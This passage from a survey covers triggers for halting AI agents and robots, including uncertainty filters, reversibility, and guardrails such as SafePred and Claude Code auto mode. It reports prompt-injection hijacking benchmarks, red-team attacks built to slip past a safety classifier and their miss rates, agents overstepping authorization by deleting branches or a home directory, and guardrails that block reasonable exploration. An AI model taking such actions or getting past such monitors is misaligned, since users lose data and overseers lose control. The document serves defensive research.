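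That is a large improvement, but every sequence in the test needed stopping, so the result doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good sequence. In a separate demonstration, a person controlling the arm could still make the careful tilting movements the game requires. The blocks also started in roughly the same arrangement each time. Seo and colleagues say the filter could recognise an entirely different tower as unfamiliar but could not work reliably with it.

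Disagreement helped most when the training data contained few failures. In another version of the car task, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 expert runs, which never became unsafe, with varying numbers of random runs, some of which did. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that a filter classified correctly. With no random runs, LatentSafe scored 50%, no better than guessing, and UNISafe scored 84%. With 50 random runs the scores were 84% and 93%, and with 500 both were 97%. The disagreement score therefore substituted for data about failures, and added nothing measurable once that data was plentiful. Such data is often expensive to collect in dangerous work, so a substitute is useful. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) later adopted UNISafe's uncertainty term in its own filter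 for the same purpose.

### Avoiding unfamiliar outcomes while planning

An agent can use the same idea earlier, when choosing a plan. This matters because planners tend to favor actions whose results the model overestimates. If a model wrongly predicts that a walking robot will move fastest by throwing itself forward, a planner that searches for speed is likely to find that action.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *MOReL* for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't experiment. They trained four models and treated a combination of state and action as unknown if any two models' predictions for it differed by more than a threshold. Whenever an imagined run reached an unknown combination, it moved permanently to an artificial state called HALT, which carried a large penalty. The policy therefore learned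 to avoid actions whose results the models couldn't predict.

HALT exists only in the imagined runs, so the finished policy has no check that stops it when it acts. It may behave badly if something pushes it into an unfamiliar state. The construction has still been influential. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the canonical method of its type, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar inescapable state, but with a reward of zero instead of a penalty.

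Kidambi and colleagues proved that a policy cannot do much better in the pessimistic model than in reality. If the model has the right starting states, then:

score in the model − real score ≤ 2γ*R*α / (1 − γ)²

Here *R* is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The error α is the largest difference between the model's probability for any outcome and the true probability, across all state-action pairs marked as known. If *R* is 1 and γ is 0.99, total scores can range from −100 to 100. If α is 0.001, the model can overstate the real score by about 20. If α is 0.01, it can overstate the score by 198, nearly the whole 200-point range, so the guarantee is useful over long periods only if the model is extremely accurate.

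The theorem also defines a known pair as one for which that accuracy is guaranteed. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues treated a pair as known when their models agreed, which doesn't guarantee accuracy. MOReL still worked well. Across 20 combinations of simulated walking robots and datasets, it had the best average score in 12, while the strongest earlier method led in 5. When the researchers planned with a model but no HALT state, performance often rose at first and then collapsed as the policy exploited the model's errors.

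MOReL's pessimism couldn't make up for poor training data. A simulated four-legged robot scored about 3,660 when MOReL learned from a partly trained policy's movements, but only about 1,000 when it learned from random movements.

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, used a gentler penalty. Their planner imagines many sequences of actions and applies a reconstruction score, a common test for novel observations, to each predicted state. The cost of a plan is:

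distance from the goal + *w* × sum of the reconstruction errors

Suppose plan A ends at a distance of 2 from the goal and its reconstruction errors add up to 12, while plan B ends at a distance of 4 and its errors add up to 2. The planner adds the distance to the errors multiplied by a weight *w*, and chooses the plan with the lower total. If *w* is 0.25, the totals are 5 for A and 4.5 for B, so it chooses B, the more familiar plan. If *w* is 0.125, the totals are 3.5 and 4.25, so it chooses A. The planner can still choose an unfamiliar plan that ends close enough to the goal, whereas MOReL's HALT state ends the imagined run.

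In simulations, Jing and Boularias had a robot push small particles, push a rope, and move a cloth. The novelty cost reduced the remaining distance from the goal by 7% for the particles, 27% for the rope, and 42% for the cloth. These figures are averages over only five scenes per task, using whichever weight worked best for that task. With a weight of 0.125, the robot did worse on the particle task than with no novelty cost. The method also scores the predicted state without the action, so it could miss mistakes like an imagined car jumping back to safety. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the planner is also biased against any state it hasn't seen, including good ones.

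### Learning when to say "I don't know"

These systems show that disagreement can be useful, but they don't limit how often an agent will have to halt. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) studied how to set such a limit in *Knows What It Knows*. Their learner must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know". After each "I don't know", it sees the correct output, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate prediction makes the whole run a failure. The aim is to keep the probability of failure below a chosen level and limit the total number of "I don't know" answers, even if an adversary chooses the questions.

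The simplest method works when one hypothesis on a finite list is true and the observations contain no noise. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the observations so far. If they all make the same prediction, that prediction must be right. If they disagree, the learner outputs "I don't know" and receives the correct answer, which eliminates at least one hypothesis. With 90 hypotheses, it can therefore output "I don't know" at most 89 times.

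Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where one customer starts a fight unless a particular peacemaker is also there. The owner doesn't know who either is. With 10 customers there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs, so the disagreement rule leaves the owner uncertain on at most 89 evenings. Memorising the result for each group of customers might take 1,024. The disagreement rule needs fewer because one evening's result can rule out many pairs, and each pair implies a result for groups the owner has never seen.

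Noise makes learning slower. The method needs about 185 observations to estimate a biased coin's probability of landing heads to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 to estimate it to within 0.01.

Some simple rules can also take an enormous number of questions to learn. Suppose an action is safe only if certain conditions hold, and the learner must discover which of 40 yes-or-no conditions matter. A learner that guesses "unsafe" when it is uncertain, and is then told whether it was right, makes at most 41 mistakes. A learner that is never allowed to be wrong may have to say "I don't know" about a million times. This difficulty matters less for halting. If there is no noise, the first learner's only mistakes are calling safe actions unsafe, which would cause needless halts. The second learner asks so many more questions because it must also be right about the unsafe actions, which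 an agent could decline to take.

The framework came from research on exploration, where an unknown outcome is a reason to try the action and learn from it. A halting agent uses the same information to decide when to stop. If the outcome might be irreversible, someone else has to tell the agent what the action would do.

### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a theoretical agent that gets its answers from a mentor. The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world models and gives each one a prior weight, the probability that the model is true before the agent has seen any evidence. It updates the weights as observations arrive. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined weight is greater than β, a number that sets how pessimistic the agent is, and then finds the policy with the best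 worst-case result across those models.

Suppose three models have weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A new shortcut would earn 0.9, 0.8 or 0, depending on which model is true, and the usual route would earn 0.6 under all three. If β is 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models. The worst result is then 0.8 for the shortcut, so the agent takes the shortcut. If β is 0.98, the agent must consider the third model too. The shortcut's worst result falls to 0, so the agent takes the usual route.

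Before acting, it decides whether to defer. It draws one world model at random according to the current weights, and one model of the mentor's behaviour in the same way. Let *X* be the reward that this mentor would earn in this world, *Y* the agent's own best worst-case reward, and *Z* a random positive number. The agent defers if:

*X* > *Y* + *Z*, or *Y* = 0

If *X* is 0.9 and *Y* is 0.6, the mentor appears to have an advantage of 0.3. When *Z* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent then defers 15% of the time. It always defers when *Y* is 0, because every available policy might then earn nothing. Disagreement between the models affects the decision indirectly, because a model that predicts a terrible result lowers *Y* and so makes deferral more likely.

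Cohen and Hutter prove that, with a high enough β, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event. The event could be a catastrophe that its designers don't know how to define, provided a program could in principle recognise it within limits on computing time and memory. The proof uses a "doom model", which makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, and then predicts a reward of zero forever. If *w* is the doom model's prior weight:

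probability that the agent never causes the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / *w*

Until the event happens, no observation can distinguish the doom model from the true one, so their weights rise and fall together. Misleading observations can lower the true model's weight, but the chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%. Suppose *w* is 1 in 10,000 and β is 0.999999. The agent then considers the doom model unless that model's weight falls to one in a million, a hundredth of where it started. While the agent considers the doom model, any action that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or defers, and the chance that it ever causes the event first is at most 1%.

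The agent also eventually becomes useful. Its expected reward approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of deferring approaches zero. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more often than the mentor does. But Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long any of this takes.

The approach has considerable drawbacks. Computing the agent's beliefs is infeasible except with very simple sets of models. In a post with the same title as the paper, michaelcohen (2020) also says that a practical approximation might lose the safety results. He suggests one possible approximation, in which an adversary looks for a simple model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad.

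The guarantee also requires a prior that includes the true world among its models and gives the doom model enough weight. More complicated events generally have doom models with less weight, so guarding against them requires a higher β, which makes the agent more cautious about everything. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while so that many of the false models lose weight before the agent takes over.

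The guarantee doesn't cover the mentor's own actions. If the mentor causes the event, it is no longer unprecedented, and the agent may cause it again. The theorem also doesn't distinguish disasters from harmless new events. A doom model for "someone orders a new brand of coffee" is as easy to write as one for many disasters, and an agent with a very high β will be reluctant to place the order. michaelcohen says it isn't clear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident in its safety. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah agrees that avoiding drastic actions in new situations would do much to prevent a catastrophe. But he doubts that a method with no information about human values can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

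### When the models share a mistake

Both theories assume that the truth is among the hypotheses. Li, Littman and Walsh leave the case where it isn't as an open problem, and a robot's ensemble very likely falls into that case. Five networks with the same design and training data can agree on a wrong prediction.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested UNISafe on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it travelled 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. The disagreement score stayed low and the car hit an obstacle. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulation of a robot pushing a block. On a slippery floor, the error in the block's predicted position nearly tripled, while disagreement between three models fell by about a quarter. The models made little use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes, so they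 had no basis for predicting anything different.

The encoder can cause the same problem. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter has to treat a safe state and an unsafe one alike if the encoder maps both to the same latent state. Adding more models that use the same encoder would not separate them.

In these failures, either familiar actions had different effects or the models never received information about what was different. Disagreement is better suited to detecting actions that are missing from the training data, such as a careless pull on a Jenga block. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that UNISafe assumes the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and encounters no unknown disturbances while it works. Cao and Bansal's own filter becomes more cautious when observations depart from the world model's predictions, but only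 after the car is on the slippery surface.

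## The case for watching effects: cost, harm and reversibility

On a third view of halting, unfamiliarity matters only when it changes an action's cost, harm or reversibility, so the agent should estimate those effects directly. For example, a robot can drop a sheet of paper even if five world models disagree completely about where it will land. But the robot should not drop a heavy box when all five correctly predict that it will land on someone's foot.

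A predicted effect can indicate how large the loss could be, which a novelty score can't. It also gives the user something to judge. They can respond sensibly to "this will delete the only copy of your thesis", but not to "this observation is 4.1 standard deviations from the training data".

### A cost limit as an alarm

An early version of the idea came from robotics. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021), Farid, Veer and colleagues wanted a detector that would raise an alarm if denser obstacles made a drone fly worse, but not if the lighting changed and the drone flew just as well. They therefore counted a new set of environments as out-of-distribution only if the policy's average cost was higher there than in training.

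Their method starts with a limit on expected cost. The designers choose a spread of possible policies before seeing any data, adjust it by training on a sample of environments, and draw one policy from the result. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") then provides a limit that holds with a chosen probability, such as 99%:

expected cost in environments like the training ones ≤ average cost on the training sample + margin

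The margin shrinks as the sample grows, and widens the further training has moved the spread of policies from its starting point.

If the robot's costs later run well above the limit, either it has been unlucky or its surroundings have become harder. When costs lie between 0 and 1, the chance of such bad luck over *n* trials is at most:

exp(−2 × *n* × excess²)

The excess is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. Farid and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to lift mugs, with a cost of 0 for a success and 1 for a failure, and obtained a limit of 0.1. Suppose the arm then fails on three of the next four objects. The average cost is 0.75 and the excess is 0.65. The chance of bad luck producing an average this high is at most 3.4%, so the detector raises an alarm at the 5% level. If the arm fails on two objects out of ten, the excess is 0.1 and the formula gives 82%,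 so there is no alarm. When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm.

The researchers also tested a drone, whose cost rose as it came closer to an obstacle. One new arrangement of obstacles looked different but left the average cost almost unchanged. MaxProb, the check on the policy's highest action probability, flagged 100% of the test sets from this arrangement. A related check called MaxLogit flagged 98.6%, and the cost test flagged 0.1%. The researchers wanted the detector to ignore changes in lighting in the same way, but the experiments didn't include them. When a fan produced a wind of about 5 metres per second, which the drone's depth camera couldn't show, the costs rose and the cost test raised an alarm.

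The drawback is that the robot must incur the costs before the test can use them. When the researchers narrowed the gaps between real obstacles, ten flights weren't enough to reach the 95% confidence they required. An operator could use such a test to decide when to ground a fleet of drones, but it can't prevent the first crash. Farid and colleagues suggested using predicted costs instead.

### Warning before the crash

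A year later, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, built a predictor that warns during the flight. It uses the last four depth images from the drone's camera to predict whether the flight will end in a collision, and updates 20 times a second. The warning has to come half a second before a collision because the drone needs that long to stop.

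This predictor learned from outcomes, although an input check could use the same images. The researchers ran the drone's policy on 20,000 simulated obstacle courses and recorded which flights crashed. So a scene can look odd without triggering a warning if the drone usually gets through scenes with the same relevant features.

Plain accuracy would be a poor target for such a predictor. If 5 flights in 100 crash, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time. Farid and colleagues let the designer weight missed crashes more heavily than false alarms and proved a separate limit for each kind of error.

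| Obstacles | Flights that crash without a predictor (simulated) | Proven limit on wrong predictions | Wrong predictions in simulation | Wrong predictions in 15 real flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 |
| Some hidden behind others | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 |

All three mistakes in the real flights were false alarms. The predictor stopped the drone before each of the 11 crashes that would otherwise have happened.

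The proven limits apply to new obstacle courses of the same kind as those in training, but not to the drone's first encounter with power lines. The predictor has no way to signal that the limits no longer apply.

### Consequences on a computer

An action on a computer may have effects that appear only much later. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to set up a Python project and tried to change the whole machine's version of Python. The step looked helpful because it would have let the project run, but other software on the machine depended on the old version, and repairing the damage could have meant reinstalling the system.

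SafePred is a guardrail, a separate check on each action an agent proposes. It first uses a language model to turn safety documents into a list of policies. A language model also acts as the world model. It receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the plan, the recent steps and the policies. It then predicts, in ordinary language, the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, including whether the action would create an obstacle the agent couldn't reverse. SafePred doesn't simulate a long series of future screens, because errors would build up from one to the next.

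The model then lists the policies that the predicted consequences would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, SafePred withholds the action and sends the agent an explanation. The agent proposes another action and, if necessary, rewrites its plan. For the Python project, a sensible revision would be to create a separate environment that leaves the system's Python version unchanged.

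Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent. OS-Harm contains desktop tasks in which planted instructions or the agent's own mistakes can cause harm. WASP tests whether instructions planted on web pages can hijack an agent. The researchers measured the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety policies, the share it completed, and the share in which it did both. HarmonyGuard, an earlier guardrail, checks actions against policies without predicting future effects.

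| Guardrail | OS-Harm: complied | OS-Harm: completed | OS-Harm: both | WASP: complied | WASP: completed | WASP: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% | 51.2% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 15% | 77.4% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 23% | 92.9% | 76.2% | 67.9% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 34% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 96.4% |

SafePred made the agent both safer and more useful, which is unusual for a safety check. It's less clear that long-term prediction was responsible. The largest gains came on WASP, where Chen and colleagues classed every attack as a short-term risk. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, compliance was 93.2% without a guardrail and 100% with SafePred, a difference of about three tasks. In a test that involved only labeling single steps in WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard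 89.5%.

The explanations seem to matter a great deal. When the researchers removed the step-by-step advice, the agent complied on all the long-term tasks but completed only 15.9% of them, compared with 22.7% when it had no guardrail. The quality of the predictions matters too. With one of the weaker language models as the world model, the agent completed 19% of OS-Harm tasks, fewer than with no guardrail. Chen and colleagues found that such models often misclassified reasonable exploration as serious risk. There is a separate dispute about how far these predictions can be trusted in unfamiliar situations.

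### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies a check on effects to everyday work. It used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file, unless the user had turned the prompts off. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and tended to stop reading them carefully. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with three tiers of automatic decisions:

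1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
3. A classifier built on a language model checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

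The tiers sort actions by what they could do. Anthropic likewise instructs the classifier to judge an action by its real-world impact instead of the wording of the command. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines what the script would do. More than twenty default rules cover irreversible deletion, leaks of internal data, weakened security and changes to shared systems.

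The classifier must also decide whether the user authorized the action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, although the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine. The command was ordinary, but auto mode would block it because the deletion was irreversible and the request was vague. The decision does not depend on novelty, so an odd but harmless command can go ahead.

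Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that they don't lead it to a bad decision. It also removes command results, which might contain planted instructions. The classifier has two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. The second reasons step by step, but only about actions the first has flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
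|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorized, usually in an attempt to help. The second stage reduces needless blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 harmless actions, but it lets more harmful actions through. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20 actions in 10,000 are harmful and each needless block counts as a loss of 5. The second stage then reduces the loss from needless blocks by about 4,000 and adds about two misses, so it's worthwhile unless each miss counts as a loss of more than about 1,950.

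The 17% represents nine misses in a sample of only 52 actions, so it could easily have been several points higher or lower. Better prediction of effects wouldn't have prevented most of the misses that Anthropic examined, because the classifier had correctly identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

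The session normally continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route, not to work around the block. Auto mode stops the agent and brings in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If no user is available, it ends the process. A false alarm is therefore a minor disruption, usually requiring one retry, but the agent also gets several attempts before anyone checks.

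Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were by then approving 97% of requests. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. A clearly dangerous command is also easier for auto mode's classifier to judge than one whose danger depends on what the user meant.

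Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the classifier, and Anthropic's improvements cut the share that the classifier missed from 12% to 7%. Another evaluator made 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions, and none succeeded. Little of that result can be due to auto mode, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

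Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In April, they tested an early version of auto mode with requests that left the agent's authority unclear. According to BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 unsafe actions, or 81%. The classifier missed 70% of the unsafe actions it checked. The figures imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, because the first two tiers had already let them through. An edit inside a project is easy to reverse on its own, but it can still change what a later command does.

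A later improvement gives the classifier the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work, so the classifier can consider what the command would destroy. The agent that deleted a home directory by mistake lacked this kind of information.

### What it takes to undo an action

Reversibility is an attractive test for when to halt because it doesn't require a complete theory of harm. If someone can fully undo an action, a mistake wastes little more than the time it takes to notice and repair it.

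"Undo" has a stricter meaning than most software suggests. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent must already have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and nobody outside must have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the last condition if anyone has read it. An audit log of every change may meet the first condition without giving anyone the authority to reverse them.

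A backup may not fully undo the reset command that erases customers' records. If the agent restores the backup an hour later, it erases any orders that arrived during that hour. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in small experiments with files, where restoring a saved copy recovered the original text but destroyed a colleague's later edits. A more careful procedure merged the two versions when the edits were in separate paragraphs and left the file alone when they overlapped.

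They sort actions into five classes, from R0 to R4. An R0 action changes nothing, and an R1 action can be reversed exactly. An R2 action can be reversed except for a small, known difference that the person accepts, such as an empty table left behind in a database. Destructive changes within a closed system generally belong in R3. R4 includes deliberate disclosure to outsiders and any action the system doesn't recognise. By default, the system checks with a person before any action in R2 or above.

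Assigning the classes takes judgment. One of the two authors reviewed 148 tools with the help of an AI system and agreed with the draft class for only 75. The disagreements often came from different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs and could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 of them. Their system would have prompted a person before all 29 actions, while a simple rule that prompts before every write would have caught 18. Their system would have caught the other 11 only because of an added precaution, which treats an agent that has read data as able to leak it through a web request. In 1,209 harmless runs, their system would have prompted a person 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times. Sorting actions by reversibility therefore caught more attacks in this sample but didn't reduce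 interruptions.

A reversible action can still be harmful. A passenger whose flight is wrongly cancelled may get a refund but still miss a funeral. *POLAR* (2026) partly accounts for this by giving each action by a customer-service agent a numerical score. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full score. If another action can only compensate for it, the score falls in proportion to what would be lost, so an action with a starting weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.3 scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63. An action with effects outside the system scores zero. The system rejects actions whose scores are too low.

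### Learning what can't be undone

Robots rarely have a list of tools with known inverses, so they have to estimate reversibility from experience. One method, described in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), trains a neural network to predict which of two shuffled observations from the same run came first. A door is open before it is closed about as often as the reverse, so the network can do no better than a probability of 0.5. An intact vase always comes before the same vase in pieces, so the probability approaches 1. The agent treats a transition as irreversible when this probability is above a threshold, according to Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*.

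The method needs no human labels, but the order of events is only indirect evidence of whether an action can be undone. If a robot always opens a certain drawer and never closes it, the data will make opening the drawer look as permanent as breaking a vase. The data also contain no order for an event the robot has never seen.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) uses a small number of human labels to teach an agent which states are irreversible. If a robot gets permanently stuck during a run, every state after that point is irreversible and every state before it was reversible. A person can therefore find the point by checking the middle of the run, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. A run of 16,000 steps needs about 14 labels rather than one per step. The agent learns to avoid irreversible states, and it asks for help when it classifies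 its current state as irreversible. On difficult simulated tasks it needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps of training, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

That kind of request comes after the damage, which is acceptable if a person can put a fallen object back on the table. To halt in time, the agent must apply the estimate to the state its action would produce. Even then, an accurate estimate may not be enough. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a set of simulated tasks in which robots can spill materials or push objects out of reach, includes a shield that intervenes before a failure. The shield could accurately predict whether the robot would be able to recover, but intervening worked mainly when the robot could still steer away. *Learning to Undo* (2025) reports a similar result in two simple environments. An agent that could return to an earlier state had over 99% fewer catastrophic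 failures and illegal actions, but using the order-based estimate without that ability could make the agent perform worse.

### Harms that nobody listed

A check on effects needs a way to tell which effects are bad, and usually someone has to write that down. Suppose a cleaning robot's rules prohibit broken objects, spills and blocked exits. When the robot meets its first pet and proposes to wash it with soap, it may predict the result perfectly and find no violation. Chen and colleagues trace SafePred's failures to weak reasoning and the quality of its policies. Those policies include a general one against drifting from the user's goal, which catches some unlisted harms, but washing the pet might well seem to serve the goal of a clean house.

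The opposite mistake is to assume that an effect is harmful because it's unfamiliar. The same robot may bump into a balloon for the first time and be unable to predict where the balloon will go. UNISafe would count the bump as a failure if its models' predictions differed enough. An effect-based check could allow the bump if it can identify the range of possible outcomes as harmless.

Even a listed harm may depend on the situation. In *OSGUARD* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), the typical case is an agent that fulfils an ordinary request in a damaging way. For example, a user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history. Clearing the browser's entire history would do this but also delete records of other sites that the user wanted to keep. Whether the command is harmful depends on what else is in the history.

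The best of the four guardrails tested classified 79.9% of individual actions correctly, but only half of those from tasks with hidden complications of this kind. It then supervised an agent on 45 such tasks. The agent completed 17 tasks unsafely without the guardrail and 15 with it. The number of safe completions stayed at 28, because the guardrail corrected one unsafe run and stopped one that would have succeeded. The sample is small, but the guardrail apparently missed many of the same details as the agent.

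An agent can also search for problems that no rule mentions. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh and Ok (2026) have the agent predict the intended effect of an action, suggest specific ways the action could be wrong, and test each one without changing anything. Before clearing the history, for instance, the agent might suspect that the list includes other sites, and check. On difficult tasks in simulated apps, this raised the success rate by 14.9 percentage points over the best alternative when the model used its extended reasoning mode, and by 25.2 points when it didn't. The agent still has to think of the right problem to test for, which is hardest in an unfamiliar situation.

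### What is left for a novelty signal

Novelty can therefore indicate when to trust an estimate of effects less. Waghmare and Sufi's system already uses it in a crude way, by putting any action it doesn't recognise in the most serious class. With an input check, the drone's operator could also see when an obstacle course is too unusual for the failure predictor's proven limits to mean much.

How much unfamiliarity should matter depends on the stakes. Suppose asking counts as a loss of 5, and restoring a file from a saved copy counts as a loss of 2. The agent should then edit the file without asking, however strange the situation is, because even a certain mistake would be a smaller loss than asking. Suppose instead that the action is irreversible and a mistake would be a loss of 1,000. If the model estimates a 0.004 chance of harm, the expected loss is 4 and the agent should proceed. But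 if the situation is unfamiliar, and past estimates in such situations were five times too low, the corrected estimate is 0.02 and the expected loss is 20. The agent should then ask, even though the predicted effect is the same. This calculation requires evidence of how wrong the estimates tend to be in unfamiliar situations, which a novelty score alone doesn't provide.

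## Which trigger catches more of the dangerous cases

Researchers usually compare triggers by running trained agents in simulation, altering the sensors or physics partway through, and checking which detectors flag the change, which they call an anomaly. Most report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen abnormal moment a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC is convenient because it doesn't depend on a particular threshold.

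### Changed observations and changed physics

The tests use Nasvytis and colleagues' distinction between sensory anomalies, which change only what the agent observes, and semantic anomalies, which change how the environment works. For example, noise in a robot's distance sensor is a sensory anomaly, while stronger gravity is a semantic one.

Input novelty should be good at catching sensory anomalies, because the observation itself changes, but poor at catching semantic ones, at least at first. Suppose someone waxes a warehouse floor overnight and it looks the same to the robot in the morning. The novelty score stays low. Disagreement between world models may stay low too, as it did when Cao and Bansal's simulated car entered a slippery zone. Only prediction error responds directly, and only after the robot has braked once. If the robot then skids into positions or speeds it has never experienced,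 the other two signals may also rise.

Semantic anomalies may also be the more harmful kind. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern applied four kinds of sensor fault and four kinds of physical change to agents in seven simulated environments. In six of the seven, every physical change reduced the agent's average reward more than any sensor fault did. A lunar lander's score fell from 214 to between 124 and 186 with sensor faults, and to between 81 and 118 with physical changes. Danesh and Fern chose the size of each fault and change, so the comparison doesn't prove that physical changes are worse in general. But a trigger shown to work only on sensor faults may miss the most harmful changes.

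### Waiting for the outcome

For several years the leading detectors relied on prediction error. Danesh and Fern's main detector was an ensemble of forecasting networks called RIQN. A detector that forecasts 10 steps ahead can't respond until at least 10 steps after an anomaly begins. Forecasting one step ahead allows a faster response, but readings from a slowly drifting sensor may almost exactly match the forecast.

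In 2023 Haider and colleagues introduced PEDM, an ensemble that predicts a range of possible next states from the current state and action, then compares them with the actual next state. According to Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM matched RIQN on Danesh and Fern's tests and did much better on a new set of physical changes.

Nasvytis and colleagues then showed that PEDM misses noise that becomes correlated over time. Earlier tests had mostly added noise that was independent from one step to the next, whereas a smudge on a camera lens distorts every image in a similar way. The researchers therefore kept the amount of noise constant throughout each run and made it correlated over time from a random moment. Suppose a sensor's errors are +1, −1, +1, −1 and then become +1, +1, +1, +1. A detector that measures only the size of each error can't detect the change, even though the second series will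 push a robot steadily off course.

PEDM's average AUROC was 0.59 on correlated sensor noise and 0.57 on correlated disturbances to the environment. Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, which calculates hundreds of statistics from the last 10 observations, beat every other detector in 28 of these 30 tests. PEDM beat DEXTER on sudden, severe changes. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, PEDM scored between 0.90 and 1.0 on five severe changes, while DEXTER scored between 0.55 and 0.71. With a rule that adds up evidence over time, PEDM raised the alarm within three steps on average, while DEXTER needed at least 50.

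Even a clear prediction error may not indicate danger. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) compared a world model's predictions with what happened over the next 16 steps. When they increased gravity by 50%, a simulated walking figure repeatedly fell, and the error rose with each fall. When they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick, the error also rose sharply, but the quadcopter regained its balance without help. An emergency stop in mid-air could have done more damage than the broomstick. They suggest giving more weight to errors that matter for safety, such as errors in predicting a car's sideways movement. Choosing those weights requires some knowledge of the task.

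### What newer detectors catch

Many detectors need someone to choose a threshold, which is difficult if nobody knows what the anomaly will look like. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, found a way to avoid choosing one. Their agent's world model estimates the current state from two sources, its memory of earlier steps and the newest image. They compare this full estimate with three others, which use only the memory, only the image, or neither. An observation counts as normal if:

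gap between full and memory-only estimates ≤ gap between full and neither − gap between full and image-only

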